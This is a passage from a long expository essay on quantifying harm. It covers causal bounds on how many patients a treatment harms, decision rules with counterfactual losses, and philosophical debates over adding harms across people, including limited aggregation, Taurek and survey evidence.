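The two ranges still overlap, but the hospital now knows that Treatment 2 harms at least one patient in 20. If the test predicted perfectly who would survive untreated, the ranges would shrink to exactly 0 for Treatment 1 and 10% for Treatment 2. Kallus proves that the range shrinks to a single value only in cases like this, where everyone in a group has the same outcome under at least one of the two options.

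The blood test also lets doctors improve on giving everyone Treatment 2 by giving it only to severe cases. Kallus shows that when each group gets the option with the better average outcome, the data can never prove that anyone would have done better with the other option, but they usually can't rule it out either. Here, up to 10% of patients might have done better with the other option.

Mueller and Pearl's survey works in much the same way, because a patient's own choice can serve as a covariate. In their example, using that choice fixed the share of men harmed at exactly 21%. Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026) say in *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* that this exactness is peculiar to the example and that real data rarely determine the exact share.

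Researchers can also make the mild assumption that the two potential outcomes aren't negatively correlated, meaning that patients who would do well untreated are at least as likely as others to do well with treatment. The upper limit then falls to P(Y0 = 1) × P(Y1 = 0), which is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for both treatments.

That assumption is false for the men in Mueller and Pearl's example, where it would cap the harm at 0.21 × 0.51, or about 11%, when the true figure is 21%. A drug that helps some people through the same mechanism that hurts others could easily violate the assumption, and a harm estimate matters most for such drugs.

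### Which losses the data can settle

Some decision rules account for what might have been without needing the unknown share. Koch and Imai (2026), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, let a loss (a utility with the sign reversed) depend on all of a person's potential outcomes. They prove that trial data determine the difference in expected loss between any two policies if and only if the loss is additive, meaning that it is a sum of terms that each depend on the decision and just one potential outcome. The loss may also include a part that depends on several potential outcomes together, as long as that part is the same for every decision, because it then cancels out when two policies are compared.

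In one example, a judge can release a defendant, release him under supervision or detain him until trial. The judge's loss includes the cost of each option and of any new crime. It can also include regret for needless severity, which applies when the judge supervises or detains someone who would have committed no crime under a milder option. This loss is additive, but adding a penalty for releasing someone who commits a crime that supervision would have prevented makes it non-additive, because that penalty depends on two potential outcomes.

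Suppose 70% of defendants would commit no crime if released and 80% would commit none if supervised. If the judge supervises everyone, the average regret is 0.7 times the regret for one needless supervision, and we can estimate the 0.7 from a trial. If the judge releases everyone, the average penalty depends on the share of defendants who would commit a crime when released but not when supervised. By the same reasoning as for the treatments, that share could be anywhere from 10% to 30%.

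If supervision never causes a crime, the figure is exactly 10% and the problem disappears. More generally, Koch and Imai prove that for yes-or-no outcomes, every loss can be written in additive form if the options can be ordered so that moving up never makes anyone's outcome worse. For a drug, however, this means assuming that it harms nobody.

With only two options, an additive loss always ranks policies the same way as some ordinary loss that depends only on what actually happens. So when a doctor is choosing between a drug and nothing, trial data can fully determine what her decision rule recommends only if the rule is equivalent to an ordinary one. Under the harm-averse rule, for example, the value of treatment is the rise in average utility minus λ times the expected harm. A trial measures the rise but not the expected harm, which drops out only when λ = 0. Koch and Imai's earlier work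 with Strzalecki showed that a harm-averse preference can be coherent, but someone who holds it will often need more than a trial to act on it.

With three options, an additive loss can express preferences that no ordinary loss can. If the judge could only release or detain, regret for needless detention would have the same effect as a bonus for every release that ends without a crime. When the judge can also order supervision, that bonus favors release over detention and over supervision by the same amount. A judge who regrets needless detention much more than needless supervision therefore needs an additive loss to express the difference.

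### Capping the worst case

Policymakers still have to choose when the share harmed is unknown. Scauda and colleagues start from the treatments people already receive and look for the change that raises the average outcome most, subject to a cap on harm. The cap must hold even if the true harm is the largest amount consistent with the data.

For yes-or-no outcomes, the policymaker solves the problem by ranking patients. For each group of patients on each current treatment, she calculates the average gain from switching to the best treatment for that group, then divides it by the largest share of those patients whom the switch could harm. She switches patients in order of this score, highest first, until she reaches the cap.

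Their example has two groups of patients and three treatments, called arms 0, 1 and 2. Arm 1 is best for group 1, with a success rate of 65%, and arm 2 is best for group 2, with a success rate of 95%.

| Patients | Success now | Gain from switching | Largest possible harm | Gain per unit of harm | Rank by gain | Rank by score | Rank by score if not negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
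| Group 1, arm 0 | 15% | 0.50 | 0.15 | 3.3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Group 1, arm 2 | 20% | 0.45 | 0.20 | 2.25 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Group 2, arm 0 | 55% | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Group 2, arm 1 | 65% | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The six combinations of group and arm are equally common. Suppose the policymaker caps harm at 2% of all patients. If she prioritizes patients by the score, she can switch everyone in group 2 who isn't already on arm 2, along with 13% of the group 1 patients on arm 0, which raises the overall success rate by 12.8 percentage points. If she prioritizes them by gain alone, she reaches the cap after switching 80% of the group 1 patients on arm 0, and the success rate rises by only 6.7 points. With a cap of 7.5% or more, she can switch everyone, so the order no longer matters.

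Under this ranking, most group 1 patients on arm 0 have to wait while patients who already do much better go first, even though they have the worst prospects and the most to gain. A switch to a treatment that works 95% of the time can harm at most 5% of people, so a cap on harm favours groups whose best treatment is almost sure to work. Scauda and colleagues acknowledge that the people the cap is meant to protect, those whom a change would make worse off, needn't be the worst off. They also note that a cap on total harm doesn't protect every subgroup.

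Under their solution, patients who switch always get the best treatment for their group, never a middling one. This holds for any yes-or-no outcome but can fail when outcomes vary by degree. Suppose the current treatment gives 30% of patients a utility of 2 and the rest 0. A safe alternative gives everyone 1, and a strong one gives 60% of patients 2 and the rest 0. Switching everyone to the safe treatment raises the average from 0.6 to 1, with an expected harm of 0.3. Switching two-thirds of patients to the strong treatment also raises the average to 1, but the expected harm could be as high as 0.4.

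Scauda and colleagues also reanalysed I-SPY2, a breast cancer trial that compares several treatments with a shared control. They used records of 987 patients in ten arms, divided into four subtypes by the receptors on their tumours. Success meant that no invasive cancer remained after drug treatment. A high rank here means a strong case for moving patients off a treatment.

Ranking by average gain put only the control treatment for triple-negative cancer in the top tier. Only 19% of those patients responded to it, compared with 66% on pembrolizumab. The worst-case score added the control treatment for both HER2-positive subtypes. (The paper's text names one of these subtypes twice, but the response rates suggest that it means both.) Under the assumption that the outcomes weren't negatively correlated, the top tier again held only the control treatment for triple-negative cancer. So which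 treatments a regulator would consider dropping first depends partly on an assumption that the trial can't check.

The data behind the two additions are limited, with 12 control patients in one subtype and 19 in the other. In simulations with groups as small as the real ones, the method recovered only about half of the true top three or top six. Scauda and colleagues present the reanalysis as an illustration and warn against using it as clinical advice.

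### Assuming a correlation

Li and colleagues avoid the bounds by assuming a correlation, ρ, between a patient's outcomes under different treatments. Their learning program, which subtracts a penalty for harm, uses this assumption to estimate the harm rates and adjusts the recorded outcomes for them. It then applies a standard learning method to the adjusted records, repeatedly updating its estimate of each treatment's long-run value for a patient in a given condition.

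If outcomes follow a normal distribution, the probability of harm is

Φ((m′ − m) / s), where s² = σ² + σ′² − 2ρσσ′

Here m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the outcome under the chosen treatment, m′ and σ′ are the same for the reference treatment, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Suppose a treatment raises the average outcome by 1 and both standard deviations are 1. The data then fit ρ values of 0, 0.5 and 1 equally well, but the probability of harm is 24% if ρ is 0, 16% if ρ is 0.5 and zero if ρ is 1.

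Li and colleagues therefore recommend trying several values of ρ. On the synthetic HIV records, with a penalty of 5, the program's harm rate was 8.1% with ρ = 0, 10.9% with ρ = 0.5 and 11.3% with ρ = 1. The rate looks fairly stable, but it's hard to know how much this comparison shows about the effect of the assumption, because their table lists the same harm rate, 26.8%, at all three values of ρ for the program without a penalty. Their own formula implies that this rate should normally change with ρ.

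More data would not fix a wrong ρ. Li and colleagues prove that the program gets close to the best possible policy as records accumulate, but the proof requires the estimated harm rates to approach the true ones. With the wrong ρ, the estimates generally won't.

Simulations show another limit, this time on what a larger penalty can achieve. These are results for a simple simulated world with two possible actions, where choosing at random gives a reward of 1.548:

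| Penalty | Reward | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2.304 | 0.126 |
| 0.1 | 2.264 | 0.070 |
| 0.3 | 2.060 | 0.047 |
| 0.5 | 1.712 | 0.043 |
| 0.9 | 0.981 | 0.043 |

The smallest penalty removes almost half of the harm and barely worsens the program's performance. Raising the penalty from 0.5 to 0.9 removes no more harm and makes the program perform worse than random choice. One possible reason is that the penalty applies to how often harm occurs, while the table shows its average size.

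### Harm along separate paths

A treatment can harm people in one way while helping them in another. In *Path-specific harm decomposition*, Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026) derive bounds for the share of people harmed directly and the share harmed through an intermediate step, such as a drug's side effects. The two shares needn't add up to the share harmed overall. In their example, the direct effect harms half of the population and the indirect effect harms the other half, but each person's harm is offset by a benefit from the other effect, so nobody is worse off overall.

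Yan and colleagues applied the method to Moving to Opportunity, an experiment that offered randomly chosen low-income families housing vouchers for moving to less poor neighbourhoods. Earlier studies found that moving improved adults' mental health on average. Yan and colleagues estimate that the offer left between 34% and 48% of adults with worse mental health than they would otherwise have had. The range is 32% to 46% for harm through channels other than neighbourhood poverty. For harm through neighbourhood poverty, it is 4% to 94%, which rules out very little.

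The share harmed counts everyone whose score on the psychological distress scale worsened, however slightly, so many of these adults may have barely changed. The estimates for the separate paths also assume that no unrecorded factor affects both how poor a neighbourhood people end up in and how distressed they are, which the voucher lottery can't guarantee.

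## Adding harms across people

Even if we knew exactly how many people each of two policies harms, we couldn't rank the policies without knowing how badly each person fares. The usual way to get a single figure is to work out the harm to each person and add up the results:

total harm = h₁ + h₂ + ... + hₙ

Here h₁ is the harm to the first person, h₂ the harm to the second, and so on for all n people. Under uncertainty, each h is an expected harm. Beckers and colleagues note that Richens and colleagues get from harm to individuals to harm to society this way.

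The simple sum assumes that a unit of harm to one person equals a unit of harm to anyone else. Measuring each person's utility separately doesn't establish this. If we double every number on Ben's utility scale, the scale still fits all his choices between gambles, but every harm to him now counts twice as much relative to a harm to Ann. Somebody has to decide how to compare the two scales. Health economists often use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year in full health, which counts the same whoever lives it.

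Adding harms also assumes that only the total matters, so enough tiny harms can equal one enormous harm. *How Do People Balance Death against Lesser Burdens?* (Luptakova and Voorhoeve, 2023) describes a hypothetical ailment so mild that it causes a loss of 0.001 QALYs a year. Someone who has it from age 20 to 80 loses 0.06 QALYs, while someone who dies at 20 instead of 80 loses 60, so a thousand cases of the ailment equal one death. A Norwegian proposal gives triple weight to people with large health burdens, which raises the number to 3,000, but enough mild cases still equal one death.

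The principle has caused trouble in practice. In 1990 a state commission in Oregon ranked treatments by cost per QALY and put tooth capping above surgery for appendicitis. The state dropped the ranking after a public outcry.

### Killing one to save five

Beckers and colleagues argue that adding up harms avoids a notorious problem with adding up utilities. Billy, who is healthy, walks past a hospital where five patients will die unless each gets a different organ, and the only available organs are Billy's. If life is worth 1 and death is worth 0, killing Billy gives a total utility of 5 and leaving him alone gives 1. Beckers and colleagues say that adding up harms instead favors leaving him alone. If the default is that everyone continues in their current state of health, taking the organs harms Billy, and leaving him alone harms nobody.

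Their own definition doesn't support this. If the hospital leaves Billy alone, the patients die rather than continue in their current state of health. Suppose each patient's current health is worth 0.4 and a transplant would raise it to 1. The definition counts inaction as a cause whenever acting would have changed the outcome, so the harm to each patient is min(0.4, 1) − 0 = 0.4. The five deaths add up to a harm of 2 and killing Billy is a harm of 1, so a hospital that minimises harm should kill him.

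The result depends on the patients' default utility. Billy's default is 1 throughout.

| Default for each patient | Harm of leaving Billy alone | Harm of killing Billy |
|---|---|---|
| Full health (1) | 5 | 1 |
| Current health (0.4) | 2 | 1 |
| Barely alive (0.2) | 1 | 1 |
| Death (0) | 0 | 1 |

Leaving Billy alone is less harmful only if the patients' default is below 0.2, and it harms nobody only if their default is death. With ten patients, the cut-off would fall to 0.1.

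A default of death makes some sense if a patient's "current state" means the course she is on rather than how she feels today. But with that default, failing to save these patients could never harm them, even if a surgeon had five donated organs available and let them die. Beckers and colleagues objected when Richens and colleagues got much the same result for untreated patients. Beckers and colleagues could use one default when there are donated organs and another when the only organs are Billy's. That would give the right answer in both cases, but whoever picks the defaults would already have to know that the surgeon may not take Billy's organs.

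The harm-averse rule of Richens and colleagues has a different weakness here, because the λ needed to forbid killing Billy rises with the number of patients saved. If the default action is to leave Billy alone, killing him to save five patients does a harm of 1 and a benefit of 5, so the rule forbids it only if λ is above 4. With ten patients, λ would have to be above 9.

What most people object to is the killing, and a sum of harms makes no distinction between killing and letting die. That isn't necessarily a reason to give up the sum. As Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, points out, someone can add up harms without limit when deciding whom to rescue and still think it wrong to kill one person to achieve the same end. On that view, Billy's protection comes from a separate rule against killing. (Beckers and colleagues also suggest treating Billy as a group of one that bears a disproportionate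 share of the harm, which requires a penalty on top of the sum.)

### One death and a great many headaches

A fairer test of adding harms across people is a case where nobody is killed. Norcross (1998) describes one in *Great Harms from small benefits grow*. Agnes, a young woman in a remote village, has a fever, and a traveller has a dose of antibiotics that would save her. A billion people are about to have a moderate headache for 24 hours, and for some reason the headaches will not happen if Agnes dies. Almost everyone thinks the traveller should save her.

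The principle behind that reaction is that one premature death is worse than any number of such headaches. Norcross argues that most people are committed to denying it, because they accept three other claims:

- It is better that one person die than that five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying.
- It is better that five million people each run that risk than that each of them has a moderate headache for 24 hours.
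- If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. This is called transitivity.

It follows that one death is better than five million headaches. *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance* (Dougherty 2013) gives the cases that support the first two claims. In one, somebody can direct a deadly gas so that it certainly kills one person, or let it spread so that five million people each face a one-in-a-million risk of death. Killing the one person looks better, because the expected number of deaths from spreading the gas is 5,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 5. If the risks are independent, the chance that nobody dies is about 0.7%, and the chance that at most one person dies is about 4%.

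In the other case, someone with a headache drives to the pharmacy for a painkiller and so takes a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal crash. That seems reasonable, and it seems no less reasonable if five million people do the same.

Someone who accepts both claims but still thinks the death is worse than the headaches has a circular ranking, in which the death is worse than the headaches, the headaches are worse than the risks, and the risks are worse than the death.

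Simply summing the harms and accepting Norcross's conclusion avoids the circle. If the drive is worth the risk, a headache must be at least a millionth as bad as death, so five million headaches are at least as bad as five deaths.

### Driving and poison gas

Beckers and colleagues deny that there is a circle, because the small risk comes from driving in one comparison and from poison gas in the other. People drive every day without crashing and treat the risk as practically zero, while a frightening new gas makes the same risk feel larger than it is. There are therefore four things to rank. Suppose a headache is a ten-millionth as bad as death:

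| What happens | Total harm |
|---|---|
| Five million people are exposed to the gas | 5 |
| One person dies | 1 |
| Five million people have a headache | 0.5 |
| Five million people drive, and we treat the risk as zero | 0 |

This ranking includes every judgement in Norcross's circle without contradiction. The true probability of harm from the gas is enough to put it at the top, so its risk doesn't need to be exaggerated. The judgements are consistent only because the ranking ignores the risk of driving.

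But the ranking holds only when the number of headaches is low. Twenty million headaches have a total harm of 2, which is more than the harm of one death. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that if we just add harms, some number of headaches will always outweigh a death, so their point about driving and gas doesn't justify the belief that no number could.

We can test their reply by considering one source of risk at a time. Suppose the risk always comes from driving. Someone who treats that risk as zero has to prefer five million drives to one death, although about five of the drivers will die. Now suppose the risk always comes from the gas, and people can reach the pharmacy only by walking through a street with traces of it. Someone who counts that risk in full will tell them all to stay at home with their headaches. The circle disappears in both cases, but only because one of Norcross's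 claims is dropped. Beckers and colleagues plausibly explain why people accept both claims, but it doesn't follow that a planner who knows the two risks are equal should treat them differently.

In Dougherty's version, the source of risk never changes. A patient has swallowed poison and, if untreated, will get a headache and then die. One antidote is certain to save her but leaves the headache. The other saves her and cures the headache, but has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing nothing, in which case she dies. Most people would let a doctor use the slightly riskier antidote, and if that is acceptable for one patient, it seems acceptable for the next. After enough patients, it is nearly certain that about one in every billion has died and the rest have been spared a headache. The doctor has then cured a great many headaches instead of saving a life, which most people say is wrong.

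This argument assumes that whatever a doctor may do once, she may do any number of times. It doesn't need transitivity, or even the idea that some outcomes are better than others. Dougherty quotes Derek Parfit, who held that we can usually ignore a very small chance, but not when we take it a very large number of times. Parfit's view would block the argument, but it would also mean that at some point the doctor must refuse a patient the antidote she gave to everyone before, even though this patient's own risk is still one in a billion. Dougherty defends the assumption, but he doesn't say whether we should give up the tolerance of tiny risks or the priority of saving a life.

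### From a headache to a death in small steps

Norcross also has an argument that doesn't involve risk, in *Comparing Harms* (1997). Almost nobody thinks that one sprained ankle is worse than a billion headaches. Many sprained ankles are likewise worse than one broken ankle, and Norcross continues in this way to mutilation and then death. If enough cases of each misfortune are worse than one case of the next, then by transitivity enough headaches are worse than one death.

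One way to resist the argument is to reject a step in the chain, perhaps by claiming that a single death is worse than any number of lesser misfortunes. Norcross questions whether anyone can seriously believe that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe, and he finds it even less plausible that a step lower in the chain fails.

A defender could still hold that there is a threshold of seriousness, and that no number of harms below it outweighs a harm above it. Among harms above the threshold, enough slightly milder ones could always outweigh a worse one, so no single misfortune would have the special status that Norcross finds incredible. The chain would still stop before it reached headaches. Luptakova and Voorhoeve describe views of this kind, which put the threshold where a harm becomes a substantial obstacle to a good life. But such views imply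 that one harm just above the threshold outweighs a billion harms just below it that are almost as bad.

Another way to resist is to give up transitivity. Norcross shows the cost with a runaway trolley whose driver can send all the cars down one of three tracks. On the left track they kill one person, on the middle one they break a million people's legs, and on the right one they give ten billion people mild headaches. Suppose the death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs are better than the headaches, and the headaches are better than the death. Whichever track the driver picks, another would have been better, so nothing he can do is right. (If he does nothing, one car goes down each track, which is worse than any of the three.)

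Norcross prefers to accept that headaches can outweigh a death. He points out that we already accept similar trades, since raising a speed limit can be right even though it kills a few people to save many a little time. The example is persuasive, but drivers both gain and lose from the same policy, whereas Agnes would gain nothing if her death prevented other people's headaches.

### Adding only comparable harms

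Many philosophers think the mistake is to add harms that differ too much in severity. *Double Threshold Prioritarianism* compares curing one person of a deadly pancreatic cancer with curing 40 million people of a half-hour headache, and many people would find it wrong to cure the headaches. It then compares treating one broken leg with treating two broken arms, and treating the arms doesn't seem obviously wrong. Under limited aggregation, the number of harms matters in the second choice but not in the first.

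In T. M. Scanlon's version of the idea, we should take account of how many people suffer each harm if the lesser harm is serious enough to be "relevant" to the greater one. Otherwise, we should prevent the greater harm, however many people would suffer the lesser one. Frances Kamm's Principle of Irrelevant Utilities similarly excludes gains and losses that are too small to matter when others have much more at stake.

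*How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve 2014) gives the most explicit version. In it, everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help. The claim is stronger the more the person would gain and the worse off she would be without help. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it. The rule is to satisfy the group of relevant claims with the greatest total strength. So a large number of people facing life confined to bed can outweigh one death, but no number of people facing a very minor harm can.

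This view needs a reason why small claims drop out entirely instead of counting for little. According to Hart's *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, one of Voorhoeve's answers starts from what people may do for themselves. It would be wrong for me to save my own finger instead of a stranger's life, so my finger has no place in a rescuer's decision about that life. *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (Voorhoeve 2015) bases the limit on sympathy. As Hart summarizes it, Kamm's reason is that even considering the finger would disrespect the dying person.

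These reasons are attractive, and they explain why a billion lost fingers can no more outweigh a death than one can, because none of the billion owners may save her own finger instead of a stranger's life. They are less helpful for deciding how serious a harm must be before many such harms can outweigh a death. People will disagree about whether someone may save his own hand instead of a stranger's life, and the answer determines whether a thousand lost hands can outweigh a death.

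### Choices that depend on who else is there

The difficulties start when there are more than two groups. Suppose that a mild impairment counts as 0.11, a severe one as 1 and a death as 9.5, and that mild impairments are relevant to severe ones but not to death. A rescuer can save one person from death, 20 from severe impairment or 200 from mild impairment. Comparing these options in pairs again produces a circle. Saving the 20 takes priority over saving the one (20 against 9.5), saving the 200 takes priority over saving the 20 (22 against 20), and saving the one takes priority over saving the 200, because mild impairments are not relevant to death.

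When all three groups are present, the mild claims don't count because they compete with a death, and the rescuer should save the 20. If the dying person then dies before help can arrive, the rescuer should save the 200 instead. The choice between the 20 and the 200 therefore depends on whether someone the rescuer was never going to save is still alive.

Tomlin doesn't think this is fatal, because a rule about whom to save is different from a ranking of outcomes. Even a utilitarian's choices can go in a circle. Suppose three candidates are competing for one prize. The onlookers would be happiest if A won and least happy if C did, but C would be wretched at losing to A in particular. A utilitarian would then choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Larry Temkin, who applies limited aggregation to which outcomes are better, has to deny that "better than" is transitive, which is much harder to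 accept. Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, argues that circular choices cause two problems even for Voorhoeve's rule about whom to save, and that Voorhoeve's solution to them fails.

Tomlin's objection concerns groups whose members have different claims. A claim has to be strong enough compared with some other claim. The obvious choices for that other claim are the strongest one on the opposing side and the strongest one on either side. Both choices have strange results, which the same weights can illustrate.

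Suppose a harm counts only if it is serious enough compared with the harms facing the opposing group. One person in group A is dying, and ten people in group B face severe impairment. If a death has a weight of 9.5 and a severe impairment a weight of 1, we save B, because 10 is more than 9.5. Now suppose ten people facing mild impairment, with a weight of 0.11 each, join each group. Those in A count, because the most serious harm in B is severe impairment, but those in B don't, because someone in A is dying. A's total rises to 9.5 + 10 × 0.11 = 10.6 while B's stays at 10, so we now save A, even though we added the same harms to both groups.

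We could instead compare each claim with the strongest claim on either side. Suppose group A has 100 people facing mild impairment and group B again has ten facing severe impairment. A's claims total 11 and B's total 10, so we save A. If a dying person then joins A, the 100 mild claims no longer count, because they are too weak compared with the dying person's claim. A's total falls to 9.5, so we now save B because A gained a member in greater danger.

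### Two wards or one

Joe Horton has pressed a related objection, which Hart restates with hospital wards. Hart assumes that a death counts the same as two cases of paraplegia, four lost limbs or eight lost fingers, but that lost fingers are not relevant to a death. They are relevant to paraplegia. A hospital faces two separate choices:

| Choice | Option 1 | Option 2 | Whom to save |
|---|---|---|---|
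| First | 1 death | 5 lost limbs | the 5 limbs |
| Second | 100 cases of paraplegia | 1,000 lost fingers | the 1,000 fingers |

Now suppose administrators merge the wards, so that the hospital must save either everyone under option 1 or everyone under option 2. Some versions of limited aggregation still favor option 2, because they match the limbs against the death and the fingers against the paraplegia. Hart regards that as absurd. If the choice had been only between the death and the fingers, preventing the death would have taken priority, and the merger adds a hundred cases of paraplegia to option 1 but only five lost limbs to option 2. An option that already had priority shouldn't lose it by gaining more people, with worse injuries, than the other option gains.

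Supporters of limited aggregation should therefore pick option 1, but then merging two decisions into one reverses both choices. Hart shows that no version of limited aggregation can avoid such reversals. He also argues that the reversals aren't so bad, because value often depends on combinations. A football team with the better player in every position can lose to a team whose players work well together. Similarly, a threat to somebody's life can change whether harm to a finger matters.

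The football comparison shows that adding the parts can mislead. But we can see footballers interact when they pass to each other, whereas the critics doubt that a death and harm to a finger interact. The reversal also creates a practical problem, because which patients get treated would depend on whether a health service makes its decisions ward by ward or all at once, and that is usually an administrative accident.

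Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, uses cases with risk to argue that no partly aggregative view can be adequate. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that the same argument works without risk, and that these views really conflict with certain principles about making several choices over time, which Wu gives independent reasons to reject. If Wu is right, Horton's argument does not refute partly aggregative views, but anyone who holds one has to accept that a series of correct decisions can add up to a result that would have been wrong to choose in a single decision.

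### Not counting at all

A more radical response is to refuse to add harms even when they are equal. In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) denied that rescuers ought to save five strangers rather than one just because there are more of them. He argued that every loss is a loss to a particular person, and that no one loses more because others lose too, so when five people die, no one suffers a harm five times as bad as death.

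Taurek would toss a coin to decide whether to save one person or five. Sanders explains the toss as a way of showing equal concern, since it gives everyone a 50% chance of survival, and notes that this applies even to a choice between one person and ten billion. With one against five, the toss results in 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3 expected deaths, compared with 1 if the rescuer saves the five.

*Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012) makes the usual objection to Taurek. It accepts his point that five deaths may be no greater a loss to anybody than one, but asks why the additional losses should count for nothing. Taurek's defenders can reply that these losses do count, because each of the five gets the same chance of rescue as the one. That's true, but the one would get the same chance if there were a million others instead of five, so the extra people make no difference to what the rescuer should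 do.

Taurek also argued from what people may do for themselves. Parfit (1978) breaks this argument into steps in *Innumerate Ethics*. Suppose we can save either X's life or Y's arm. First, if the choice were Y's, he would be allowed to save his arm. Second, what we ought to do must be the same as what Y ought to do. So it can't be true that we ought to save X's life. Parfit asks whether some difference between us and Y could make the second step false. An obvious candidate is that Y would lose his own arm by saving X, while we would lose nothing.

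It may be possible to favour the larger group without adding up harms. Henning, in *Numbers without aggregation*, argues that the people affected have a claim to a say in the rescue because of what they stand to lose, and on that basis defends saving the greater number, with some qualifications. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, also tries to make numbers matter without counting them directly, and ends up with a form of limited aggregation. Both views would rule out tossing a coin to choose between saving one person and saving ten billion, though neither would give a policymaker a total harm to minimise.

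### What people accept

Philosophers on all sides appeal to what most people think, but until recently they had little evidence of what that was. Luptakova and Voorhoeve asked a sample of British adults to advise a health service that could fund only one of two programmes. One choice was between curing a fatal disorder and a nail disease that causes minor discomfort, and the other was between curing the fatal disorder and paraplegia. At first each programme would cure 100 people. Respondents who chose to save the lives then said how many people the other programme would have to cure to be equally worth funding, or that no number would be enough.

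After excluding people who ranked the three conditions in an unexpected order, along with a few faulty responses, Luptakova and Voorhoeve had 389 respondents. No number of nail cases was enough for 71% of them, but only 13% said the same about paraplegia. Their combined answers fell into these patterns:

| Pattern of answers | Share |
|---|---|
| Enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh the lives, but no number of nail cases can (limited aggregation) | 33% |
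| Enough cases of either can outweigh the lives (full aggregation) | 12% |
| No number of either can outweigh the lives | 12% |
| None of these | 44% |

Only about one person in eight answered as the simple sum requires, while one in three answered as limited aggregation requires.

The 44% is the most surprising figure. Most of these people gave equal priority to curing 100 people of a fatal disorder and 100 people of paraplegia, many after rating the fatal disorder much worse. Luptakova and Voorhoeve suggest that some may reason as Taurek did, that if a person may save himself from paraplegia instead of saving a stranger's life, a health service may treat the two groups equally. Others may simply have disliked choosing. In earlier American studies that Luptakova and Voorhoeve review, 12% of respondents gave equal priority to conditions of different severity when the question reminded them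 that the other group would go untreated, and 43% did when it asked which group would benefit more.

The pattern behind limited aggregation has appeared before, though. In one of those American studies, with 827 participants, 40% would always cure ten people of quadriplegia rather than up to a million people of paralysis in one foot. Only 7% said the same when the alternative was curing up to a million people of paraplegia. The newer *Eliciting Distributive Preferences in Health Care Resource Allocation* also found that most respondents didn't maximise the total benefit. They generally preferred smaller gains for more people when the gains were below 4.6 years of full health, and larger gains for fewer people when they were above that.

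A majority can be wrong about ethics, and respondents to these surveys had little time to think and didn't have to make the three choices in Norcross's circle. The results matter more for whether the public will accept a rule, as Oregon found. The Netherlands already uses a form of limited aggregation. Its health institute will pay up to €80,000 per QALY to relieve the heaviest burdens of illness and up to €20,000 for the lightest ones it covers, but a condition that takes less than 0.1 QALYs a year from a patient has no claim on money that could save lives. This cut-off stays the same when a dying patient joins either side, so it avoids Tomlin's puzzle about what to compare a claim with. But it also excludes a condition that takes 0.09 QALYs a year from each patient, even if a million people have it, and the British survey didn't ask people where they would set such a cut-off.

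## Weighting probabilities before adding

Adding up expected harms makes a 1% risk of death for each of 100 people as bad as one certain death. People's choices don't follow probabilities that closely. In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) proposed that people choose as if they multiplied the value of each outcome by a decision weight instead of its probability. The weight is generally lower than the probability, but often higher when the probability is low. This may partly explain why people buy both insurance and lottery tickets.

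A probability weighting function, w, turns each probability p into a weight w(p). Two groups of researchers have suggested using w(p) in place of p when adding up harms, but they apply it to different probabilities. Heidari, Barocas and colleagues (2021), in *On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes*, apply it to each person's overall chance of harm. They consider a single kind of harm that a person either suffers or doesn't, so a policy that exposes n people to risks of p₁, p₂ and so on has a perceived total harm of

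w(p₁) + w(p₂) + ... + w(pₙ)

Beckers and colleagues apply it to the probability of each context. For one person, the weighted harm is

w(q₁) × h₁ + w(q₂) × h₂ + ...

where q₁ is the probability of the first context, h₁ is the harm the person suffers in it, and so on through every context in the model. They then add the results across people. This version can handle harms of different sizes. Beckers and colleagues describe the first formula as a simple case of their own, but the two are sure to agree only if each person suffers the harm in at most one context.

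### One unit of harm among 100 people

Heidari and colleagues use a function from Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, which in its simplest form is

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α)

If α is 1, every weight equals its probability. A lower α raises the weight of probabilities below about 37% and reduces the weight of those above that. At about 37%, the weight still equals the probability. With α = 0.65, the value used from here on, a 1% risk gets a weight of 6.7% and a 50% risk gets 45%.

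In their example, a policymaker must impose one unit of harm on one of 100 equally deserving people. The harm could fall on Bob for certain, on Bob or Chloe by coin toss, on one of three people, or on any of the 100 by lottery. The table adds a version with ten people.

| Who is at risk | Expected harm | Sum of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| One person, for certain | 1 | 1.00 |
| Two people, at 1/2 each | 1 | 0.91 |
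| Three people, at 1/3 each | 1 | 1.04 |
| Ten people, at 1/10 each | 1 | 1.79 |
| A hundred people, at 1/100 each | 1 | 6.73 |

The coin toss has the lowest total because of the curve's shape. Below 37% the curve gets flatter as the risk grows, so merging two small risks lowers the total. Two people at 1% contribute 0.135 between them, while one person at 2% contributes 0.088. Above 37% the curve gets steeper, so evening out two large risks also lowers the total. One person at 90% and another at 50% contribute 1.25 between them, while two people at 70% contribute 1.20.

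Heidari and colleagues prove a general version of this for any curve that flattens up to some point and steepens after it. In the allocation with the lowest total, at most one person has a risk above zero but below that point, and everyone with a larger risk has the same risk. So the number of people at risk stays limited, however big the population. For one unit of harm and the function above, they prove that the coin toss has the lowest total for every α below 1.

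That last result depends on the value of β, a second number that multiplies (−ln p)^α in Prelec's full function and raises or lowers the whole curve. Heidari and colleagues set β to 1 in the proof but to 0.5 when they illustrate the function. With β = 0.5 and α still at 0.65, the coin toss scores 1.35 and a single certain victim scores 1, so singling out Bob ranks best.

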